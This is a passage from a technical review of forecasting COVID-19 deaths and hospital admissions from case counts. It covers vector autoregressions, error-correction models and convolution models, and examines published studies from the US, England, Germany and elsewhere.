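| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.304 | 0.394 |

For instance, deaths in week 3 are 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.304. If cases start 10% above trend, deaths will be about 1.6%, 3.0% and 3.9% above trend in weeks 2, 3 and 4. Deaths peak in week 6, although no equation uses values more than one week old. A univariate forecast made in week 0 would not predict any of this increase, because deaths were still on trend.

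Economists call this sequence of effects an impulse response. It includes deaths among people who become cases in later weeks, so it is not a delay distribution. If cases returned to trend immediately after week 0, the effects on deaths over the next four weeks would be 0, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.12. So about 70% of the rise in deaths in week 4 comes from cases that the model itself forecast.

A forecast built up week by week like this is an iterated forecast. The alternative is a direct forecast, for which the forecaster fits a separate regression for each horizon, with deaths $h$ weeks ahead on the left and today's data on the right. In the example, the direct equation for four weeks ahead would be

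$$d_{t+4} = 0.394\,c_t + 0.2\,a_t + 0.0625\,d_t$$

The two methods agree here because the VAR is exactly right. With real data, an iterated forecast makes better use of a short series because it uses one set of coefficients for every horizon. However, a mistake in the cases equation carries over into admissions and then into deaths. A direct forecast needs no forecast of cases, but it needs a new set of coefficients for each horizon, and the separate forecasts may not form a plausible path. Direct forecasting seems safer when the forecaster doubts the cases equation and has enough data to estimate the extra regressions.

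Forecasters usually simulate to get prediction intervals from an iterated forecast. They draw a random error for each equation in week 1, feed the results into week 2 with new errors, and continue to the last horizon. They repeat this a thousand or more times and use the quantiles of the simulated deaths as the intervals. Reich and colleagues also drew the coefficients at random, so their intervals allowed for uncertainty in the coefficient estimates as well.

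### Preparing the counts

Epidemics grow by multiplication. If cases rise by 30% a week, they gain 300 in a week that starts at 1,000 and 3,000 in a week that starts at 10,000, and the random errors grow too. Forecasters therefore often fit the VAR to the logarithms of the counts, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line and makes errors at high and low counts more similar in size.

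The logarithm of zero is undefined, which is a problem for small places that have weeks with no deaths. Reich and colleagues used the fourth root instead, which turns 10,000 into 10 and leaves zero at zero. The forecaster then converts the results back to counts. Quantiles convert directly, but the exponential of an average log forecast is lower than the average count.

Taking logs also changes how the model combines earlier weeks. A convolution adds up the deaths expected from each earlier week's cases, while a linear equation in logs multiplies powers of the earlier counts. A log VAR can therefore only approximate that sum, and the approximation is likely to be worst when cases change abruptly.

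Forecasters who use daily counts need to account for the weekly reporting cycle. They can add the counts up into weekly totals, which removes the cycle but leaves a seventh as many observations. They can give each equation six indicators for the day of the week, or include counts from 7 and 14 days earlier among the predictors. They can also smooth the data with an average of the last seven days, but this average lags by about three days, which shortens the warning that cases provide.

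A standard VAR also assumes that the series are stationary, meaning that their average, their variance and the correlations between successive values stay the same over time. If they are not, the usual remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the day or week before, $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$. For logged data, this change is roughly the growth rate. With daily counts, using $y_t - y_{t-7}$ instead compares each day with the same day a week earlier, which also removes much of the weekly cycle.

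Of two common tests for stationarity, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test assumes that a series is not stationary unless the data show otherwise, and the KPSS test assumes that it is. Short series often contain too little evidence to reject either assumption. The four-state study applied both tests to 40 weeks of US excess mortality from 2020, and neither rejected its assumption. The forecaster then has to decide on other grounds whether to treat the series as stationary.

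### Choosing the lags and estimating the coefficients

Adding lags always improves the fit to past data, so forecasters use information criteria that penalise each extra coefficient. Two of the most common are the Akaike criterion (AIC) and the Schwarz criterion (SIC). For $k$ series, $T$ time points and residual covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma_p$, they are

$$AIC(p) = \log\det\hat\Sigma_p + \frac{2pk^2}{T}, \qquad SIC(p) = \log\det\hat\Sigma_p + \frac{\log(T)\,pk^2}{T}$$

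and the forecaster picks the $p$ that gives the lowest value. The determinant measures the overall size of the errors in the $k$ equations. With three series and 67 weeks of data, AIC accepts another lag if it cuts the determinant by at least 24%, while SIC requires a cut of at least 43%.

The criteria often give different numbers of lags. For the 67 weeks of Minnesota data, the best number was one by SIC, four by AIC, and two by two other criteria. The study used one lag. A test found signs of leftover correlation in the errors, which usually means a model needs more lags, but the versions with two and four lags made even worse forecasts.

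Some forecasters use their knowledge of the disease to choose the number of lags. Latorre, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *Vector Autoregression for Forecasting the Number of COVID-19 Cases*, modelled daily cases in Metro Manila together with people's movements and Google searches about the disease. For their larger model, the best number of lags was two by SIC and eight by two other criteria. They chose eight, partly because eight days cover the weekly cycle.

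Information criteria measure how well the model fits past data one step ahead, but forecasters usually want to predict deaths two to four weeks ahead. A more relevant test is to make forecasts at those horizons over a validation period, score them and keep the specification that does best. Reich and colleagues compared 56 specifications for each set of inputs on six months of forecasts, then tested the best ones on later data. Early in an epidemic, there is too little data to set aside six months for validation.

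Once the lags are fixed, ordinary least squares can estimate each equation separately. When there are many coefficients relative to the amount of data, forecasters pull weakly supported ones towards zero. Zhu and colleagues did this with a penalty on large coefficients. They also gave errors in deaths nine times the weight of errors in cases, because case counts were noisy and depended on testing. Reich and colleagues used a Bayesian prior centred on zero, which has a similar effect.

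### What Granger causality shows

Many VAR studies report tests of Granger causality. Cases Granger-cause deaths if past cases improve predictions of deaths that already use past values of deaths and the other series in the model. The null hypothesis is that the coefficients on past cases in the deaths equation are all zero, $\phi^{dc}_1 = \dots = \phi^{dc}_p = 0$. Rejecting it is evidence that cases Granger-cause deaths.

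Despite the name, this tests prediction and can miss real causes. In the worked example, cases have a coefficient of zero in the deaths equation, so they would fail the test. Yet the whole rise in deaths began with a rise in cases, which increased admissions and then deaths. Something similar may have happened in Minnesota, where neither cases (p = 0.31) nor admissions (p = 0.50) had a statistically significant effect on the next week's deaths. The two predictors rise and fall together, so a regression on 67 weeks can hardly separate their effects, and each appears to add little when the other is in the model. One week is also a short time for a new case to end in death.

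A series can also pass the Granger causality test without causing the other series. If a health authority published deaths promptly and positive tests three weeks late, deaths would probably Granger-cause cases.

A significant result also doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Latorre and colleagues forecast cases over three eight-day periods, with and without Google searches as a predictor, and measured the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the errors as a percentage of the actual counts. In September 2021, searches were highly significant (p = 0.001), but including them only reduced the error from 17.9% to 17.6%. In early 2022, with a similar p-value, including them reduced it from 74.2% to 21.4%. In August 2021, searches were not significant, and the model without them was more accurate. The value of a predictor can evidently change within months, and a test on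 past data gives little idea of how much the predictor will improve the next forecast.

### Series that trend together

Differencing makes trending series usable in a VAR, but it discards information about their levels. Suppose weekly deaths have usually been about 10% of admissions, and there are now 1,000 admissions but only 70 deaths. Deaths will probably catch up. A VAR in differences contains only the recent changes in the two series, so its forecasts cannot reflect that deaths are unusually low for that number of admissions.

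Two series are cointegrated if each drifts without a fixed average but some weighted combination of them is stationary. The vector error correction model (VECM) adds this combination to a VAR in differences:

$$\Delta x_t = \alpha\beta^{\top}x_{t-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{p-1}\Gamma_j\,\Delta x_{t-j} + \mu + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of series at time $t$, usually in logs. The weights in $\beta$ define the long-run relation, so $\beta^{\top}x_{t-1}$ measures how far the series were from it in the previous period. The coefficients in $\alpha$ determine how quickly each series moves back toward that relation, and the matrices $\Gamma_j$ contain the effects of recent changes. If the series have no long-run relation, the first term disappears and the model is an ordinary VAR in differences.

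In the example, the long-run relation is $\log d = \log a + \log 0.1$. Log deaths are 0.357 below their expected value, because there were 70 deaths rather than the expected 100. If $\alpha$ for deaths is −0.3, the first term adds 0.3 × 0.357 = 0.107 to log deaths, which raises deaths from 70 to about 78 in the next week, before any effect of recent changes.

Berta, Paruolo and colleagues (2020), in *A bivariate prediction approach for adapting the health care system response*, applied a VECM to the numbers of COVID-19 patients in intensive care and elsewhere in hospital in Lombardy during the first wave. They estimated the long-run relation by regressing one log series on the other, then used the deviations from it in a second regression for the daily changes. The model gave useful one-week forecasts after only two weeks of data, but a forecast of no change did better near the flat peak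 of intensive care demand. Berta and colleagues consider this harmless because hospitals need no sudden adjustments when demand is flat. That seems too generous, since managers at the time needed a forecast to know that demand had stopped rising.

### The Charlotte hospital study

Nguyen, Turk and McWilliams (2021) ran a longer test in *Forecasting COVID-19 Hospital Census*. They used daily new cases in 11 local counties to forecast the census, meaning the number of COVID-19 patients in 11 hospitals around Charlotte, North Carolina, plus a "virtual hospital" that treated people at home. Their data ran from 15 May to 5 December 2020. They took logs of the cases and transformed the census so that no forecast could exceed 1,000 patients, a ceiling the health system had set for planning.

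Cases led the census by about two weeks. The correlation between the two was highest at a lag of 14 days, but it stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 at all lags up to 21 days, so this estimate of the lag is not very precise. In the summer wave, cases peaked on 10 July and the census on 28 July. Nguyen and colleagues used seven daily lags and indicators for the day of the week. No number of lags between 2 and 14 had a clearly better AIC than the others, but with seven they found no correlation left in the errors.

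The estimated gap between the two transformed series was

$$g_{t-1} = \text{census}_{t-1} - 0.8013\,\text{cases}_{t-1} + 7.8266$$

and its coefficient in the census equation was −0.1265. If the census was low for the number of cases, the model made up about an eighth of the shortfall each day. The gap had no significant effect on cases, so the census adjusted to cases and not the other way round, as the restricted VAR assumes.

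The coefficients on recent changes in cases were negative, so they partly offset the effect of the long-run relation for the first few days after cases change. If log cases rise by one unit and stay there, the long-run term alone would raise the transformed census by 0.101 the next day, but the full model raises it by only 0.035. More of the increase comes later, which is consistent with the time people take to become ill enough to need hospital care.

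Nguyen and colleagues tested the model by refitting it every day from 16 June to 28 November and forecasting the next seven days, which gave 166 forecasts. The median percentage error was 5.9%, against 6.6% for an ARIMA model that used only the past census. In the worst 5% of forecasts, the error was above 13.4% for the VECM and 14.3% for ARIMA. *A predictive internet-based model for COVID-19 hospitalization census* (Turk, Tran and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier Charlotte VECM that used Google searches and a health chatbot instead of cases. That model's median error was 10.5%, though over a partly different period.

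Case counts therefore reduced the median error by only 0.7 percentage points. Seven days is well short of the two-week lead, so cases might have helped more at longer horizons, but Nguyen and colleagues did not report errors for those. The evidence for a stable long-run relation was mixed. One test supported it at the 1% level, but a Dickey–Fuller test of the gap was not significant at the 5% level. The census is also easier to forecast than deaths, because many of today's patients will still be in hospital next week.

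In January 2021 they also used the model for 60-day projections. They assumed three paths for cases and calculated the census for each. In the worst scenario, the upper end of the 80% interval peaked at about 850 patients. These projections helped the hospitals plan, but they provide little evidence of how well the model forecasts because they depended on the assumed cases.

### VARs that forecast deaths

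Tests of VAR forecasts of deaths are scarcer. *Short-term forecast of U.S. COVID mortality using excess deaths and vector autoregression* is closest to the three-series model. It fitted VARs with one lag to weekly cases, admissions and deaths in Minnesota, Wisconsin, Colorado and Georgia from March 2020 to June 2021. In Minnesota, the deaths equation explained about 92% of the variance in past deaths, mostly because each week's deaths resemble the previous week's. The study tested forecasts only for Minnesota, over four four-week periods, and re-estimated the model before each one. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how a forecast that repeated the latest count would have performed.

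| Weeks | Forecast deaths | Actual deaths | Average error of VAR | Average error of no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52–55 | 55, 67, 79, 92 | 71, 65, 38, 62 | 45% | – |
| 56–59 | 79, 95, 111, 125 | 46, 62, 67, 65 | 71% | 12% |
| 60–63 | 106, 146, 181, 210 | 89, 76, 70, 59 | 131% | 15% |
| 64–67 | 67, 76, 86, 96 | 70, 34, 47, 43 | 84% | 38% |

The study calls the results satisfactory except in weeks 60 to 63, when vaccination of older people had just reduced deaths. Its 95% intervals contained 14 of the 16 outcomes, but they were very wide. The VAR also did much worse than a no-change forecast in all three periods where the comparison is possible. Vaccination can't fully explain the errors, because the forecasts rose from week to week in every period while deaths mostly fell or stayed level. One likely reason is that a stationary VAR's forecasts move towards the average of the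 whole sample, which included the two deadly waves of 2020.

Zhu and colleagues tested one-week-ahead forecasts of deaths from October 2020. Their county forecasts, summed by state, had errors similar to those of four established models that contributed to the CDC's ensemble. This is a better result than Minnesota's, though at an easier horizon. They did not test a version without case counts, so the contribution of cases is unknown.

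Another VAR, for the New York City area, forecast cases only. In *Regional forecasting of COVID-19 caseload by non-parametric regression*, Shang, Galow and Galow (2021) modelled each of seven counties' log cases using cases in all seven over the previous three days. They then removed the less useful predictors with a stepwise procedure based on AIC. They fitted the model to data up to 23 July 2020 and compared its forecasts with data from the next 11 weeks. The average error ranged from 22 cases a day in Nassau County to 89 in Queens.

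These errors were smaller than those on the data used for fitting, but that may not be the good sign Shang and colleagues take it to be. The fitting period contained New York's huge spring wave, and errors in case counts are naturally smaller when there are fewer cases. In Nassau, an average error of 22 is considerable when the model projected a rise to about 105 cases a day by October. Shang and colleagues also gave no simple baseline for comparison.

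Some VAR studies do not test their forecasts. Khan and Lounis (2021), in *Short-term forecasting of daily infections, fatalities and recoveries about COVID-19 in Algeria*, forecast 186 deaths over the 20 days after 1 October 2020. They judged their forecasts reasonable for following the trend of the earlier data, but did not compare them with the observed figures.

### How well the model suits an epidemic

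A VAR has constant coefficients even though an epidemic's growth rate changes. If cases grow by 20% a week on the way up and shrink by 20% a week on the way down, a one-lag model of the counts would need a coefficient of 1.2 in the first phase and 0.8 in the second. A model fitted to both phases gets a coefficient in between, so its forecasts are too low during the rise and too high during the fall. More lags, or differenced logs, let the model continue the recent trend. It still cannot predict a turning point in cases, but it can predict one in deaths if cases or admissions have already turned.

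The link between the series also differs between places and changes over time. In the four-state study, the coefficient of last week's deaths in the deaths equation was 0.71 in Minnesota and Colorado, 0.59 in Georgia and 0.43 in Wisconsin, so a model fitted in one state may not work in another. Forecasters can drop old data when conditions change, but that leaves less data for estimating the coefficients. Changes over time are also a problem for a VECM. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a sudden shortage of tests could shift the long-run relation between cases and patients, and the model would then correct towards the wrong level.

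Short samples make large models unreliable. Khan and Lounis chose 18 lags for three series, so they had to estimate 55 coefficients per equation from about 200 usable days. In Charlotte, the first refits in June 2020 estimated 19 coefficients per equation from less than a month of usable data. With so few observations, some coefficients will fit random fluctuations from the past few weeks.

Small counts cause a different problem. Standard VARs assume normally distributed errors, so the interval around a forecast close to zero can include negative counts. One Algerian forecast was 63 new infections in a day, with a 95% interval of −89 to 214. Taking logs of the counts prevents this but doesn't work when a count is zero.

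A Poisson or negative binomial regression models the counts themselves and never gives a negative forecast. The Poisson model sets the variance equal to the mean, while the negative binomial model allows it to be larger. *Universal risk phenotype of US counties for flu-like transmission* used both models to forecast COVID-19 deaths by county, with case counts among the predictors. The Poisson model ranked higher for one-week forecasts, even though the counts varied somewhat more than it allows. But the ranking used only the error of the central forecast, so it didn't assess the prediction intervals, which tend to be too narrow in a Poisson model when counts vary that much.

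Bayesian dynamic linear models address the problem of fixed coefficients by letting a series' level, trend or coefficients change over time, and they do not require stationary data. *Forecasting daily new infections, deaths and recovery cases due to COVID-19* applied them to data from Pakistan. Their forecasts can still be imprecise. In a 20-day forecast from 2021, the lowest daily forecast of recoveries was 578, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2,536.

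## What happens when the forecast reaches further ahead than the lag?

Many of the people who will die four weeks from now have not tested positive yet, so a forecast of deaths that far ahead relies partly on a forecast of cases. How much it relies on forecast cases depends on the horizon, the delays between a positive test and death, and whether the epidemic is growing.

### How many future deaths are already among the known cases

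In the worked example, people who die do so 1, 2, 3 or 4 weeks after testing positive, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If cases are steady, all the deaths one week ahead come from cases already in the counts. Two weeks ahead, known cases account for 80% of deaths, because the other 20% will be people who test positive next week and die a week later. The share from known cases falls to 40% three weeks ahead and 10% four weeks ahead.

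The shares change when cases rise or fall. If cases are multiplied by $g$ each week, the share of deaths $h$ weeks ahead that come from known cases is

$$K_h = \frac{\sum_{k\ge h}\pi_k\,g^{-k}}{\sum_{k}\pi_k\,g^{-k}}$$

| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases halve every week | 100% | 93% | 67% | 27% |
| Cases are steady | 100% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Cases double every week | 100% | 59% | 18% | 3% |

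Growth lowers the shares because recent cases outnumber older ones, which is also why it shortens backward delays. Known cases are therefore least useful during a fast rise, when hospitals most need a forecast.

Suppose cases have doubled every week and have just reached 10,000, and 1% of cases are fatal. The next four weeks of deaths depend on whether the doubling continues:

| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
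|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths if cases keep doubling | 49 | 98 | 195 | 390 |
| Deaths if cases stay at 10,000 | 49 | 78 | 95 | 100 |

If a lockdown stops cases from doubling just after a forecaster predicts that they will keep doubling, the forecast of deaths will be right one week ahead, 26% too high two weeks ahead and almost four times too high four weeks ahead. Because deaths lag behind cases, this error is still smaller than the error in the forecast of cases, which would be 16 times too high for the fourth week.

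Admissions follow cases by days, so known cases stop helping to forecast admissions much sooner than they do for deaths. Meakin and colleagues cite earlier studies with mean delays from first symptoms to admission of 4.6 days in the UK and 5.7 days in Belgium. Suppose 40% of admissions happen in the same week as the positive test, 50% a week later and 10% two weeks later. If cases are steady, known cases would account for 60% of admissions one week ahead, 10% two weeks ahead and none after that. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021) report that the US hub stopped publishing ensemble forecasts of admissions beyond 14 days and of cases beyond one week, but kept its four-week forecasts of deaths. The difference in lag probably helps to explain this.

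### Filling in the missing cases

Forecasters can predict the future case counts with a separate model or assume a path for them, as the Charlotte hospitals did in their 60-day projections. They can also forecast deaths directly from today's cases, an approach suggested in *5.6 Forecasting with regression*, part of a textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos.

A direct forecast still depends on an implicit assumption about future cases. In the worked example, where the severity rate is always 1%, deaths four weeks ahead equal 1% of today's cases if cases are steady, 3.9% if they double every week and about 0.4% if they halve every week. As with a VAR, fitting the regression to a mixture of these situations gives a coefficient in between, which amounts to assuming that cases will grow at some average past rate.

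The textbook also describes how to find the source of forecast errors. An *ex ante* forecast uses only what the forecaster knew at the time, while an *ex post* forecast uses the actual later values of the predictor. If the *ex post* forecast is accurate and the *ex ante* one is not, the error comes from the forecast of the predictor. If both are poor, the error comes at least partly from the model that links the two series.

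### Lagged regression and convolution

The lagged regression that Meakin and colleagues used to forecast admissions has the form

$$a_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_{t-\ell} + \eta_t$$

The lag $\ell$ is seven days because that gave the best forecasts. The model can forecast deaths up to seven days ahead from reported cases alone, but to forecast deaths 14 days ahead it needs a forecast of cases on day 7.

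The errors $\eta_t$ follow an ARIMA model, so today's error helps predict tomorrow's. Suppose a hospital has 10 more admissions today than the model predicts from cases, and 80% of such a gap usually remains the next day. The forecast then adds 8 admissions tomorrow, 6.4 the day after and about 2 a week from now. Recent admissions therefore strongly influence the first few days of the forecast, and cases matter more later.

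The convolution model uses forecast cases at every horizon, even one day ahead, because some patients enter hospital very soon after a positive test. Meakin and colleagues ran it with EpiNow2, a free R package.

EpiNow2 can link cases to admissions, cases to deaths, or admissions to deaths. According to its technical note, *Model definition*, it assumes that delays follow a log-normal distribution, which allows for some long delays, and that counts follow a negative binomial distribution. It can also adjust for the day of the week, and it can model the number of patients in hospital by adding new patients to the previous count and subtracting those who have left.

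The user supplies a first guess at the delay, and the software revises it while estimating the severity rate from recent counts. In *Estimate a Secondary Observation from a Primary Observation*, Abbott gives a default delay with a median of about 12 days and a maximum of 30. His example on artificial data forecasts from the true later cases, so it is an *ex post* forecast and shows the method at its best.

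### The English hospital study

Meakin and colleagues forecast daily admissions to each of England's NHS Trusts for the next 14 days, repeating this weekly on 30 dates from 4 October 2020 to 25 April 2021. Most Trusts run one to three hospitals, and the number of Trusts fell from 129 to 127 over the period. The period included two national lockdowns and the spread of the Alpha variant. Daily national admissions peaked at 3,895 on 12 January 2021 and had fallen to about 100 by late April.

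England published cases by local authority and admissions by Trust, so the researchers had to estimate how many cases to assign to each Trust. If a Trust had admitted 30% of an area's past COVID-19 hospital patients, they assigned it 30% of that area's cases. They then fitted each model separately to each Trust's last six weeks of data, because they expected the relation between cases and admissions to change.

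The case forecasts came from another EpiNow2 model. It estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and assumed it would stay constant, so its forecasts could not account for a future lockdown. The model occasionally produced absurdly high forecasts, so Meakin and colleagues replaced a forecast with a simpler one if the upper end of its 90% interval exceeded the area's population or was more than 1,000 times the latest daily count.

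Seven days ahead, all the models beat the no-change baseline. In the study, relative WIS, with the baseline set at 1, was 0.84 for the model that used only past admissions, 0.83 for the lagged regression and 0.79 for the convolution. An ensemble that averaged the quantiles of these three models did best, at 0.71.

On forecasts fourteen days ahead, the convolution scored 1.09, worse than the baseline. The ensemble still scored 0.76, although the convolution was one of its three members.

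Meakin and colleagues then repeated the forecasts using true future case counts instead of forecast ones. The convolution model's 14-day score fell from 1.09 to 0.67, a 38% reduction in error, so much of its error at two weeks had come from the case forecasts. The model beat the baseline in 81 of 129 Trusts with forecast cases and in 125 with true cases.

The case forecasts failed more in some weeks than in others. At 14 days, the convolution was the best model on 12 of the 30 dates and the worst on nine. Its forecasts were especially poor on 8 November, 13 and 27 December, and 3 and 10 January. The November date came three days after a national lockdown began, and the January dates fell on either side of the start of the next one. A case forecast that extended the recent growth would have been much too high at such times. The January errors also had a large effect on the average score because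 admissions were close to their peak.

The lagged regression had similar problems. Its 14-day relative WIS was 1.33 for forecasts made on 13 December, as Alpha began to spread, and 1.23 for those made on 3 January. When true cases replaced forecast cases, these scores fell to 0.99 and 0.86. Even then, the regression scored worse than the baseline on four of the 30 dates, so errors in the case forecasts explain only part of its poor performance. The share of cases needing hospital care or the delay before admission may also have changed.

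The ensemble avoided the worst of these errors because it averages forecasts. Across all targets at 7 and 14 days, the convolution gave the best forecast 43% of the time and the ensemble 12%. But the ensemble beat the baseline on 84% of targets, compared with 75% for the convolution. A hospital manager who has to rely on the same method every week would do better with the ensemble, since nobody knows in advance when the convolution will forecast badly.

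Using true future cases instead of forecasts improved the ensemble's 14-day score by only about 15%. Meakin and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for better predictors or additional models rather than work on the case forecasts. This is reasonable for their ensemble, but a third of it came from a model that ignores cases, which better case forecasts could not improve. A new predictor would also need a lag of two weeks or more, or it would have to be forecast too. Meakin and colleagues mention people's movements and the weather as candidates with longer lags, but doubt that either would help much because neither leads directly to admissions.

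### Why the intervals come out too narrow

The lagged regression had the worst coverage of any model in the English study. At 14 days, its intervals were about a third as wide as the baseline's. Meakin and colleagues think one likely reason is that they gave the regression only the median case forecast, as if future cases were certain. Standard software does not correct for this. The textbook section *9.3 Forecasting* explains that the prediction intervals from such a regression leave out the uncertainty in the predictor forecasts.

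Suppose 8% of cases lead to admission, and the median forecast is 500 cases, which gives 40 admissions. If cases were known exactly, the standard deviation of the admissions forecast would be 6, and its 90% interval would be about 30 to 50. Now suppose the case forecast has a standard deviation of 150. This adds an error of 0.08 × 150 = 12 admissions. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the total standard deviation is

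$$\sqrt{6^2 + 12^2} \approx 13.4$$

and the correct 90% interval is about 18 to 62. The interval of 30 to 50 would contain the outcome only about 54% of the time.

To avoid this, forecasters can simulate future cases, as they do with a VAR, and run the model on each simulated path. EpiNow2's *Forecast Secondary Observations Given a Fit from estimate_secondary* describes a function that accepts either one series of future cases or several simulated series.

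The paths need to be realistic from week to week, because a convolution adds up several weeks of cases. In the worked example, deaths three weeks ahead depend on two weeks of forecast cases. Suppose the uncertainty in each of those weeks adds a standard deviation of 12 deaths. The combined standard deviation is 17 if the errors in the two weeks are independent, because they partly cancel, and 24 if they are perfectly correlated. Real errors are usually closer to perfectly correlated, since an epidemic that grows faster than expected one week starts the next from a higher level. A forecaster who draws each week's cases separately from the published quantiles will therefore still get intervals that are too narrow.

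### Does it matter which cases belong to which hospital?

Errors could also come from assigning cases to the wrong hospital. In *Quantifying the impact of hospital catchment area definitions on hospital admissions forecasts*, Meakin and Funk (2024) tested six definitions of a Trust's catchment area (the places its patients come from). They used the convolution model on 15 dates in the same period.

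The crudest definition ignored geography and assigned a Trust that had admitted 10% of England's COVID-19 patients 10% of the cases from every local authority, however far away. Two definitions used distance, one assigning cases to the nearest Trust and the other dividing them equally among all Trusts within 40 km. The other three used records of where patients from each area had gone for emergency care in 2019, for planned care in 2019, or for COVID-19 between June 2020 and May 2021.

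With true future cases, the definition without geography gave the least accurate forecasts, and the COVID-19 records and the 40 km rule generally gave the most accurate, but the differences were small. Cases in neighbouring areas usually rose and fell together, so most definitions gave a Trust a similar curve. If a definition assigned the Trust twice as many cases as it should have, the fitted admission rate would be half as high.

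The definitions mattered more when neighbouring areas diverged from the rest of the country. In late November 2020, cases were rising in Medway in south-east England, where Alpha was emerging, but flat or falling in most other places. The definition without geography did especially badly in December because it mixed the growing outbreak in the south-east with declines elsewhere.

With forecast cases, the ranking changed. At 14 days, the nearest-hospital rule did best, with a relative WIS of 0.84, the definition without geography scored 1.53, and the other four scored between 0.92 and 0.96. These scores compare the definitions with each other, not with a no-change baseline. The nearest-hospital rule's lead came largely from two dates in December, so this is weak evidence that it is better. Both tests also gave an unfair advantage to the COVID-19 records, which a forecaster in October 2020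 could not have used because they included patients admitted during and after the forecast period.

Meakin and Funk conclude that, at longer horizons, errors in the case forecasts outweigh the small gain from choosing one sensible definition of a hospital's catchment area over another. A hospital without detailed patient records could therefore use a simple distance rule and lose little accuracy.

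The two studies' results on coverage are harder to explain. The convolution model's prediction intervals were too narrow in the first study but too wide in the second, where the 50% intervals contained 60% to 70% of outcomes. Including the uncertainty of the case forecasts could have widened the second study's intervals, but they were also too wide when the model used the true future case counts, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

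### The same problem in forecasts of deaths

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, used EpiNow2 to forecast deaths in real time in the winter of 2020–21. Their convolution model calculated deaths from reported cases and, where those ran out, from forecast cases. A second model used only past deaths. They also collected forecasts from a small group of researchers and volunteers, and compared all three sets of forecasts with an ensemble of other teams' models.

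For forecasts two weeks ahead, the convolution's WIS was 1.22 times the ensemble's, the volunteers' was 1.26 times, and the deaths-only model's was 1.79 times. The convolution's WIS was about 32% lower than the deaths-only model's. The two-week horizon was actually 12 days, as it is for Monday submissions to the US hub, and many of the people who would die by then had already been reported as cases.

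At three and four weeks ahead, the convolution model began to perform worse than the volunteers as it relied more on forecast cases. Its prediction intervals also widened rapidly, because uncertainty about future cases carried over into the death forecasts. This widening seems appropriate, since coverage did not get worse at longer horizons for the death forecasts, as it did for the case forecasts.

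Reported cases can mislead a forecaster too. In early January 2021, every model predicted that German deaths would soon fall, but they did not fall for another two to three weeks. Bosse and colleagues suspect that under-reporting of cases around Christmas, which would have looked like a real decline, affected the convolution.

A later experiment shows that a good case forecast does not guarantee a good death forecast. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), participants forecast the reproduction number each week from May to August 2021. EpiNow2 turned their answers into 1,000 possible paths of cases, and then into deaths using a delay distribution and a fixed case-fatality rate. The resulting forecasts were about as good as people's direct forecasts for cases, but worse for deaths. Participants could see the cases that their answers implied,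 but not the deaths, and they could not adjust the fatality rate or the delay.

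## Do cases and admissions add anything to the target's own past?

Forecasters can often predict the next week or two of deaths or admissions fairly well from several past weeks of the same series alone. Another series is worth including only if it improves those forecasts. Researchers can test this directly by building two models that differ only in whether they use the extra series, then comparing how well they forecast a period not used to build them.

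Researchers should test both models on the same forecast dates, horizons and data vintage, and put the same effort into tuning each one. If they try 50 versions with cases and only one without, the best of the 50 may forecast better just by luck.

### Why correlation, fit and importance are not enough

Cases can have a high correlation with later admissions and still add nothing, because recent admissions may contain the same information. Suppose next week's admissions have a correlation of 0.95 with this week's admissions and 0.90 with this week's cases, and that this week's cases and admissions have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. Cases alone would explain 81% of the variance in next week's admissions. But once the forecaster allows for this week's admissions, the remaining correlation between cases and next week's admissions is

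$$\frac{0.90 - 0.95 \times 0.95}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx -0.03$$

Adding cases would therefore explain less than 0.1% of the variance that admissions leave unexplained.

A better fit to past data is also weak evidence that cases and admissions help predict deaths, because adding even a useless predictor usually improves the fit a little by chance. Ten columns of random numbers would, on average, explain about a fifth of the variance in 50 weeks of deaths.

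Machine-learning studies often report variable importance, which measures how much a fitted model depends on each predictor. One common method is to shuffle a predictor's values and measure how much worse the forecasts become. Suppose cases are always about ten times admissions, and a model forecasts next week's admissions as half of this week's admissions plus a twentieth of this week's cases. Shuffling the cases would make the forecasts much worse, so cases would appear important. Yet a model refitted without cases would forecast just as well from admissions alone.

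### The California and Massachusetts experiment

Reich and colleagues compared forecasts of daily hospital admissions made with and without case counts, using data from California and Massachusetts from October 2020 to July 2022. They chose these states because both published cases by test date as well as by report date. California's "test date" could be earlier than the test, since the state used the earliest date it had for each case, including the date of first symptoms. Test dates are closer to the time of infection than report dates, so cases counted this way should give more warning of admissions.

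All the models were seasonal VARs, which can use values from one or two weeks earlier as well as from the last few days. One type used only past admissions, and the others added cases by test date or by report date. California had two report-date series, one from the state and one from Johns Hopkins University, and their daily figures did not always agree.

For each type of input, Reich and colleagues tried 56 specifications. These combined zero to four daily lags with zero to two weekly lags, each with or without daily differencing and with or without weekly differencing, and excluded the four of the 60 combinations that had no lags. This gave 224 models for California, which had four types of input, and 168 for Massachusetts, which had three.

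During the validation period, from 7 December 2020 to 7 June 2021, every model made a 28-day forecast each Monday. The best specification for each type of input then made forecasts for the test period, from 14 June 2021 to 30 May 2022, which included the Delta wave and the first Omicron wave.

The test was a little easier than real forecasting because the models used final data instead of the figures available at the time. The test period was also not completely unseen. After a first look at the results, Reich and colleagues noticed that the report-date counts had begun to show zero cases at weekends and on holidays, which spoiled some forecasts, so they smoothed out the zeros and selected the models again. A forecaster working at the time would probably have done the same, but it adds some risk of overfitting.

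Cases led admissions by only a few days at most. Test-date cases correlated most strongly with admissions three days later in Massachusetts (0.87) and four days later in California (0.81). For report-date cases, the correlation was highest at a shift of zero or one day. Correlations were above about 0.75 for nearly all shifts of up to a week in either direction, so these short leads are uncertain.

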